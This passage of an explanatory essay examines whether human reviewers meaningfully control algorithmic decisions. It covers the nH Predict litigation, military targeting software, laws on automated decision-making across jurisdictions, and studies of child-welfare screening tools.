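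No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of physicians. UnitedHealth Group denies liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The court had just allowed the company to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs had opposed the addition in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that the company had long known that members were claiming to have overpaid for their insurance. Under a May 2026 timetable, the case would have been ready for trial around December 2027, but in September the court told both sides to propose new dates.

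### Meaningful human control

UnitedHealth's defence depends on physicians having real control over denials. Diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what counts as real control over a weapon. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase was vague, and it appealed to governments that could not agree on a definition of autonomy but agreed that people should control the use of force. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts it would not be enough for meaningful human control.

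Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** its conduct can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

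Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians could satisfy both if its engineers understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Both conditions could also go unmet even when a soldier has to press a button to fire a weapon.

Suppose software locates an enemy fighter's phone in a house and recommends that a commander strike the house. The fighter has given the phone to his brother, who lives there with three children. The software will keep recommending the strike because its data contains none of the reasons against it. The system as a whole can still satisfy the tracking condition if the commander has another source of information, enough time to use it and a real option to refuse. To satisfy the tracing condition, she or someone above her must know how often the software identifies the wrong person and must accept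 responsibility for the strike.

In 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that a sample check had found about 10% of its identifications to be wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

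If the officers' account is right, the system failed the tracking condition, because an officer who only confirms that a target is male can't tell whether he is the wrong man. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. There might still be no responsibility gap, because whoever authorised the procedure, knowing about the 10% error rate, understood the risk and had the power to demand better checks. Under the tracing condition, a senior officer would then be responsible, rather than the one who approved the name.

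Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or how well someone must understand it. Two armies with very different procedures could therefore both claim to have meaningful human control.

### Weapons policy

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, but senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Software that only suggests targets to a commander is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions,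 so those reviews would not necessarily cover a system like Israel's Lavender.

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. More than a decade later, the talks had not produced a treaty. The convention's members gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

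The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks, with Russia among the opponents. The United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution the following year. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could avoid a veto, as the ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997, but it would not bind the states that stayed out.

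### When only one option is left

A commander with time to refuse a strike may still have little choice if the software has removed the other options. Faas and colleagues tested how removing options affects a person's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each one, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it rated unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge.

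People who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups. They also thought they had done less to cause it and had known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

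Restricting the options improved accuracy only when a single action was left, so the arrangement that prevented more crashes gave the overseer almost nothing to contribute. If preventing crashes is all that matters, the company might as well let the AI act. If the company keeps the overseer so that someone is responsible, it has chosen a person who doesn't feel responsible and mostly doesn't meet the conditions of knowledge and control that responsibility requires.

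The experiment measured how responsible people felt, and people can feel responsible when they aren't. An unscrupulous designer could exploit the result by offering overseers two buttons, one of them obviously wrong, so that they feel they made a choice. Faas and colleagues reject such pseudo-choices. Their participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake. It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility onto the AI. The abstract reports no change in how responsible they considered the AI, but the results include a significant difference between the group given one option and the group given six.

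### What penalties do

Institutions can also try to make reviewers careful by punishing mistakes. What the reviewer then does depends on which mistakes they punish. Let q be the probability, in her judgment, that the AI is right in a given case. Let F be what it costs her to follow the AI when it is wrong, and O what it costs her to override it when it is right. If she considers only her own interests, she will follow the AI when

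q > F / (F + O)

The bail threshold calculation applies here too, with her penalties in place of the harms to other people. If the two penalties are equal, she sides with whichever answer seems more likely, which is what her employer should want if both mistakes are equally bad. If the penalty for a mistaken override is nine times the penalty for following a wrong recommendation, she will follow the AI even when she thinks it has only an 11% chance of being right. If the penalties are reversed, she will override the AI unless she is more than 90% sure it is right. Doubling both penalties doesn't change the threshold, but it gives her more reason to look carefully. A coordinator who risks her job by exceeding the algorithm's estimate, and risks nothing when a patient goes home too early, has almost no reason to use her judgment.

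Doctors face a milder version of this problem. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults acted as jurors in a case where a doctor had harmed a patient after receiving an AI's advice. Doctors who accepted advice to provide standard care were safer from liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice gave no similar protection. A doctor who expects to face jurors like these has a reason to accept an AI's conventional advice even when she suspects her patient is an exception.

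Penalties on the company may work better, since the company decides how many reviewers to hire and how much time they get. But a customer can't easily tell whether a supplier's human reviewers can catch the AI's mistakes. Bauer models one solution, in which the supplier promises to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. A supplier whose reviewers can't catch mistakes would have to pay more often, so a large enough promise would be evidence that the reviewers can catch them.

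The promised sum has to exceed the customer's loss, because not every failure can be proved. If a failure would cost the customer $100,000 and the customer could prove only half of all failures, the supplier must promise at least $200,000. In general, the sum must be at least 1/θ times the loss, where θ is the probability of proving a failure. Bauer assumes that θ falls when the AI that checks the work shares an underlying model with the AI that produced it, since the checker will tend to miss the same errors. The sum must also be small enough for the supplier to afford and for a court to enforce.

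Courts are the main difficulty in Bauer's model. English judges will enforce a penalty larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Keeping capable human reviewers might count as such an interest, but in the model that interest exists only if customers are paying for the reviewers, and customers will pay only if they expect courts to enforce the penalty, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the calibration for England, if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, the market moves towards large penalties and real reviewers. If they expect less, it falls back to plain compensation, which is too little whenever proof is uncertain. American courts start from plain compensation and, in the model, do not move beyond it.

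Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated these figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from contracts, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The model also does not cover penalties on individual reviewers. The rule on penalties may do little harm in practice, because lawyers can avoid it by making the payment part of the main bargain, for example with a fee that the supplier earns only if the work succeeds. A hospital buying software could negotiate such terms, but a patient like Millam had no say in the contract between her insurer and naviHealth.

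## What do laws require of the human decision-maker?

Legislators can set terms that a patient like Millam can't negotiate for herself. Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, but they differ on who that person must be, what she must be able to do, and whether anyone has to check that she did it.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A benefits office uses software to score each household from 0 to 100 on how likely it is that the household no longer qualifies for support. One family scores 87, above the office's threshold of 80, because the mother's employer paid her May wages two days early and the software counted two months' pay in April. A caseworker opens the file, sees the score in red and approves ending the family's benefit. The file contains payslips that would explain the mistake, but she spends only 40 seconds on the case and doesn't open them.

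### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a benefit has a legal effect. The EU's highest court treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so the family would be protected without having to object.

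GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the ban. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

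A bank can often rely on a contract, but a benefits office usually can't. A family doesn't receive its benefit under a contract, and consent isn't freely given when refusing means going without money. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator told the country's tax authority that the contract and consent exceptions generally don't apply to it as a public body (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, 2025). The benefits office would therefore need a law with safeguards built in.

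The Netherlands has a general provision that lets public bodies automate some decisions. It excludes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, so it doesn't cover decisions based on the family's score. Even for other decisions, the regulator considers the provision inadequate on its own, because it leaves the safeguards to the public bodies.

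If the caseworker's 40-second approval is an empty formality and no law authorises automation, the office has broken the law. If her approval counts as real involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the family has only its ordinary rights to see and correct its data and to appeal.

### When the score is the decision

The family might not have to argue about the caseworker. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a poor score to a loan applicant known in court as OQ, and a lender refused the loan. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

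The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The CJEU was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would have had to explain a score it didn't understand, while the bureau that did understand it would have had no duty to explain anything.

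In a letter published by the Dutch upper house, the Dutch government interprets the ruling as applying even when a person makes the final decision (Eerste Kamer, 2025). If a software company calculated the family's score and the office nearly always followed it, the score itself could count as the decision, whatever the caseworker did afterwards.

The CJEU did not define "strongly". Suppose the office's caseworkers end the benefit in 97 of every 100 cases above the threshold. They may be rubber-stamping the score, but if caseworkers who hadn't seen it would have ended the benefit in 95 of the same 100 cases, the score made little difference. An office that shows every caseworker the score has no record of what they would decide without it, so a court could not tell how strongly they rely on the score.

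It is also less certain that the ruling covers an office that calculates its own scores, since one organisation is then responsible for both steps. The Dutch regulator has nevertheless applied it to the tax authority's own software. The regulator accepts in its advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), that software may select people for closer review without a special law, as long as a person then actually carries out that review.

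Being selected for an ordinary check doesn't usually count as a significant effect, because it takes only some of the taxpayer's time and effort. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained to the tax authority that this changes if the same people are selected repeatedly. Its example is chronically ill or disabled people on low incomes, whose large deductions for medical costs could get them selected every year. By the same reasoning, software that only sent the family's file to a caseworker would probably be lawful, but it probably wouldn't be if it stopped the payments until she read the file.

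### An explanation the family can use

Under another article of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU explained what that phrase means in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk.

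The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form an ordinary person could follow. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

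This kind of explanation would help the family. If the office told them their score would have been 35 with one month's wages in April instead of two, they would see the mistake at once, without learning anything else about the software.

But the GDPR guarantees this information only for automated decisions. If the caseworker's 40 seconds count as meaningful involvement, the family may lose its right to an explanation of the score. In the Netherlands, the family could still rely on administrative law, which separately requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. A Dutch court might find a letter that said only "your household no longer qualifies" inadequate, but the family would probably have to appeal to get a ruling.

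### How much involvement is enough?

The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which prefers the term "meaningful human intervention", consulted on tests for it in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version, published in July 2025, kept the draft's four headings: the person, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance.

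An assessor, the draft's word for someone like the caseworker, should consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the software doesn't have. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks down a warehouse worker for clocking in late on a day when the worker had a dentist's appointment. The caseworker had the payslips but didn't have time to open them. The assessor should also know how to make the decision and understand, at least in general terms, how the software reaches its results.

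The draft sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign. The regulator wrote in its letter to the tax authority that time pressure or a confusing system can make a decision "solely automated" even if a person took part.

Giving people formal authority to overrule software isn't enough, because they may not use it. Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into profiles, and staff could correct the results. But the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, and they rarely corrected anything. The draft recommends that organisations let assessors overrule the software without punishing them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. It also says these aims can conflict, because monitoring may itself make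 assessors less willing to disagree with the software.

Several of the draft's suggestions would help an office find out whether its caseworkers are paying attention:

- count how often they override the software, as a starting point for further investigation;
- plant some wrong results and see who notices;
- mix in randomly chosen files, so that a file's arrival on the desk doesn't imply that something is wrong with it;
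- have caseworkers decide some cases before they see the score.

The draft also suggests avoiding red risk scores, since red can imply guilt before anyone has read the file.

By these tests, the caseworker's approval looks like a token gesture. However, the regulator describes its tests as an aid, not a checklist, and they don't bind a court. Respondents to the consultation had asked about the document's legal status, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

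The GDPR would give the family a practical advantage, because an organisation must be able to show that it complies, so the office would have to produce evidence of real involvement. The Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst) could not always do this. It had more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement in over three quarters of them and none in almost 15%, and it didn't know about the rest. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told it to find out whether the involvement it did report was meaningful. The tax authority's published response lists this among three serious concerns.

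### The UK's choice

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decision-making. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the reform as a shift from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The reform took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may make such decisions about people if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. If the family's score used a child's disability, the office would need either the family's explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision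 and a substantial public interest.

For most scores, the office may therefore end the benefit after a caseworker's 40-second approval, or without a caseworker. British law already allowed automated decisions on many benefits under a 1998 statute, which requires an official to be responsible for the computer's operation. Either way, the family could ask for reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal.

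Under the reform, the family gets all four safeguards if the caseworker hardly looks at the file, but loses them if she reviews it just well enough for her involvement to be meaningful. This makes sense when her review is good, because it has already given the family what the safeguards would provide. But the reform also gives the office a reason to insist that a 40-second review was enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, would probably not accept that argument. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system, take account of the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result. She must do this in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks don't count, and neither does the work of the software's designers. The ICO also tells organisations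 to record how the reviewer was involved.

Most employers the ICO questioned about automated recruitment believed that their software only supported decisions, but the ICO found that many were wrong. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which software rates applicants green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review every application, but reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submitted them.

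Two applicants for one job can therefore have different legal rights. A human decides the green applicant's case, so only the red applicant, whose decision is automated, is entitled to the four safeguards. Employers can either review everyone properly or provide the safeguards, but the ICO found that many were doing neither. If the caseworker reads files near the threshold of 80 carefully but accepts high scores without scrutiny, the family is in the red applicant's position.

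Some of these rules could still change. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. In principle, they could declare a 40-second check sufficient. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO's final guidance was due later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The caseworker would meet that standard because she had the opportunity, even though she didn't use it.

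### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR test depends on what the caseworker did, whereas the EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with what she was able to do. The Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must make it possible for the person overseeing it to:

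- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. The organisation must also tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

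None of this requires the caseworker to open the payslips. Article 14 doesn't require a person in the loop, since someone who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

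The family could argue that a caseworker with 90 files an hour doesn't have the support that Article 26 requires. But the article doesn't mention time, and no court has ruled on the point. The Act warns about automation bias but not automation neglect. The Dutch draft tells organisations to train staff about both.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation that the GDPR may not. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a person makes the final choice, so the office couldn't avoid it by saying that the caseworker made the decision.

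The family would have to wait for most of these protections. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delays the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and courts. The requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The original Act also set an August 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities were already using.

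According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the delay came about because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. The regulation also weakens a duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. It is unclear whether the family could use Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

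### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that assists federal officials as well as software that replaces them, so the government avoids much of the argument about what counts as human involvement. A department fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the answers place it at one of four impact levels.

At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where effects on people's rights, health or finances are large and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The department must also give people a meaningful explanation of the decision and tell them how to challenge it.

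The office would therefore owe the family an explanation regardless of how the caseworker spent her 40 seconds. The impact level would determine whether a person had to make the decision. Losing a benefit that the office can restore next month might count as a moderate impact, although the harm would be more serious for a family evicted in the meantime. At the upper levels, the caseworker's click might satisfy the requirement for a human decision, because the directive sets no minimum effort. The directive is an internal government rule that binds federal departments, so it would not cover most welfare programmes, which Canada's provinces run.

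### American courts

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that the score was based on groups of offenders, not on him.

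The court ruled against Loomis, noting that he could check the answers that went into his score, even if he couldn't see how the company weighted them. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score could not be the determining factor, and the judge had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges about its limits, such as the secrecy of the formula and its reliance on group data.

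The caseworker would fail the *Loomis* test, because she had no reason apart from the score. But a judge who has seen a high score can easily pass it by citing the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and nobody can tell whether those reasons alone would have led to the same sentence. The judge in Loomis's case said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

An American family would do better to rely on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case that didn't involve AI. The US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The state must give recipients notice and its reasons, and let them present evidence and question witnesses. An impartial official must decide based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision. The family could bring the payslips to the hearing and would keep its benefit until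 the official ruled.

The right to a hearing before welfare payments stop is stronger protection than most of the newer laws give, and it doesn't depend on how long the first caseworker spent reviewing the computer's output. But in 1976 the US Supreme Court decided that disability benefits don't require a full hearing before payments stop, because recipients are less likely to be destitute than people on welfare. And a family that doesn't understand the notice may never ask for a hearing.

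### Insurance denials

American states have gone furthest in health insurance, after reports such as STAT's about nH Predict. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, took effect in July 2026. It requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a claim or a request for treatment before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The final text doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a recommendation from software and one from a nurse.

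Other states' laws mention the technology explicitly. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI when reviewing treatment requests, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny one on medical grounds. The AI must also use the patient's own history, not only group data. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". This seems stricter, but people could still disagree about when advice becomes part of a decision.

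If the family's case were a medical claim in Arizona, the caseworker could not deny it, because she isn't a medical director. If a medical director denied it in 40 seconds, it would be harder to tell whether he or she had complied with the law. The law requires individual review but doesn't say how long it should take, and some denials may be obvious. Patients can appeal, but they would probably need the insurer's internal records to prove that nobody had used any judgment.

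These laws would not have helped Millam. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, and federal rules already require a physician or other qualified professional to review a denial of care on medical grounds. UnitedHealth says its physicians did this review.

### Indian courts

Some courts have set stricter rules for judges. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, issued a policy for the district courts it supervises. Judges and their staff may use approved AI tools for limited purposes, but not to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They must check the tools' results, including translations, and courts must record each use. Anyone who breaks the rules can face disciplinary action.

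The policy would not stop a benefits office from using a score, but if the family's dispute reached one of these district courts, the judge could not ask an AI whether the office was right. The difficult cases will be those where a judge uses an AI to summarise the file. If the summary left out the payslips, the AI would have influenced the result without making any finding.

### Who must do what

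The table compares the minimum human role under each set of rules.

| Rule | Who must be involved | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A competent person, unless an exception applies | Before the decision takes effect; afterwards, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | To change the result |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | A trained overseer chosen by the organisation using the system | While the system is in use | To override or reverse its output, or stop it |
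| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | For most data, nobody at first; then a person, if the individual asks | After an automated decision | To intervene, though the Act doesn't specify how |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | An official, at the upper two impact levels | Before the decision | To make the final decision |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | The sentencing judge | At sentencing | To set the sentence for reasons other than the score |
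| *Goldberg v. Kelly* (US) | An impartial official | Before welfare payments stop, if the recipient wants a hearing | To decide on the evidence at the hearing |
| HB 2175 (Arizona) | The insurer's medical director | Before a denial on medical grounds | To use independent medical judgment |
| Kerala High Court policy (India) | The judge | Throughout the case | To make every finding and order |

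## Does a required human reviewer protect the people affected?

Most of these laws depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green argues that people usually can't, and that relying on them can leave the public worse off.

### Green's argument

In 2022 Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms and sorted them by the oversight they require or recommend. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and the rest were official guidance or documents about risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.

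| What the document asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision based "solely" on automation | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | An agency can comply by adding a token approval |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | *State v. Loomis* | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Explanations and training don't reliably help people spot errors |

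Much of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from courts, where judges often overrode advice to release people. He also cites London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

Green thinks better training can help only to a limited extent, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

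Green argues that if reviewers can't do the job, requiring them lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, because the reviewer makes it look safe. When the system fails, the reviewer takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green puts more of the blame on the chief and the companies.

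He also finds *Loomis* contradictory because it lets judges use a score only if the score doesn't change the sentence, and such a score is no use to a court.

Green concludes that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for faults they know about, but it doesn't help with unnoticed faults, where a reviewer would be most useful.

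### What the rules take for granted

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will detect an unusual case and refer it to a person. Most of the others concern the reviewer's situation. Organisations assume that she knows when to step in, has the authority and controls to do it, can tell from a good explanation when a case is beyond the system's abilities, and can make up for a defective system.

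The last assumption on the list is that reviewers want to protect the people affected. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices. According to the EDPS, many approved them without a proper review, because managers set targets for the number of notices and cared less about whether the notices were right.

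Reviewers may also fail to correct unfairness when nobody is rushing them. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

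The EDPS gives an example of failure for nearly every assumption it lists, so the list shows how human review can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

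For more than a year, a technical fault fed wrong data into some of the scores. The county later recalculated them, which let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases that should have scored higher and in 15% of the others.

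The workers were far from perfect, since they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. The "correct" score is also only the algorithm's estimate with the right data, not a record of what happened to the child. Someone who ignored the tool completely would have passed this test too. But the workers hadn't ignored it, because their choices matched the recalculated scores more closely after the county introduced the tool than before.

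De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers noticed because they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which were still correct when the tool's copy was wrong. The workers also had time to look and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not do as well.

Green cites this study as an exception. It is an important one, because the county couldn't have repaired a fault it didn't know about.

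### Overrides and race

Workers in Allegheny County also kept the tool from widening a racial gap. The table shows the share of children whose cases the county investigated, or would have investigated, as calculated in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
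|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The racial gap was about the same after workers began using the tool as before, so they did more to keep the tool from widening the gap than to reduce the gap that already existed. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more families of both races, and a stricter cut-off might have narrowed the resulting gap.

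A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Stapleton and colleagues first found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but after the county sent corrected data, the workers came out 2 points ahead. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Overrides also don't always reduce racial disparities. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky used their discretion in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

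### A trial that counted injuries

The best evidence on child protection comes from a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in another American county, reported in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to visit. For a random set of families, they could look up a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

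Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not simply visit more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could discuss what had changed, such as who was now living in the home. They may also have looked for families that a visit would help, which a risk score doesn't measure.

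This randomized comparison shows that the tool helped the workers. It doesn't show whether the workers protected families from the tool's mistakes, because the law didn't allow a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool probably did better than the tool would have by itself, and were fairer to Hispanic and low-income children.

In both counties, the workers used a score to help them make a decision they had always made. They had not been added to approve a decision a computer had already reached.

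### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan involved staff in only some of the cases handled by MiDAS, a computer system the state used from October 2013 to August 2015 to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. In some cases, the computer made the finding of fraud and set the penalty. In others, it passed the case to staff, whose work could include contacting the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

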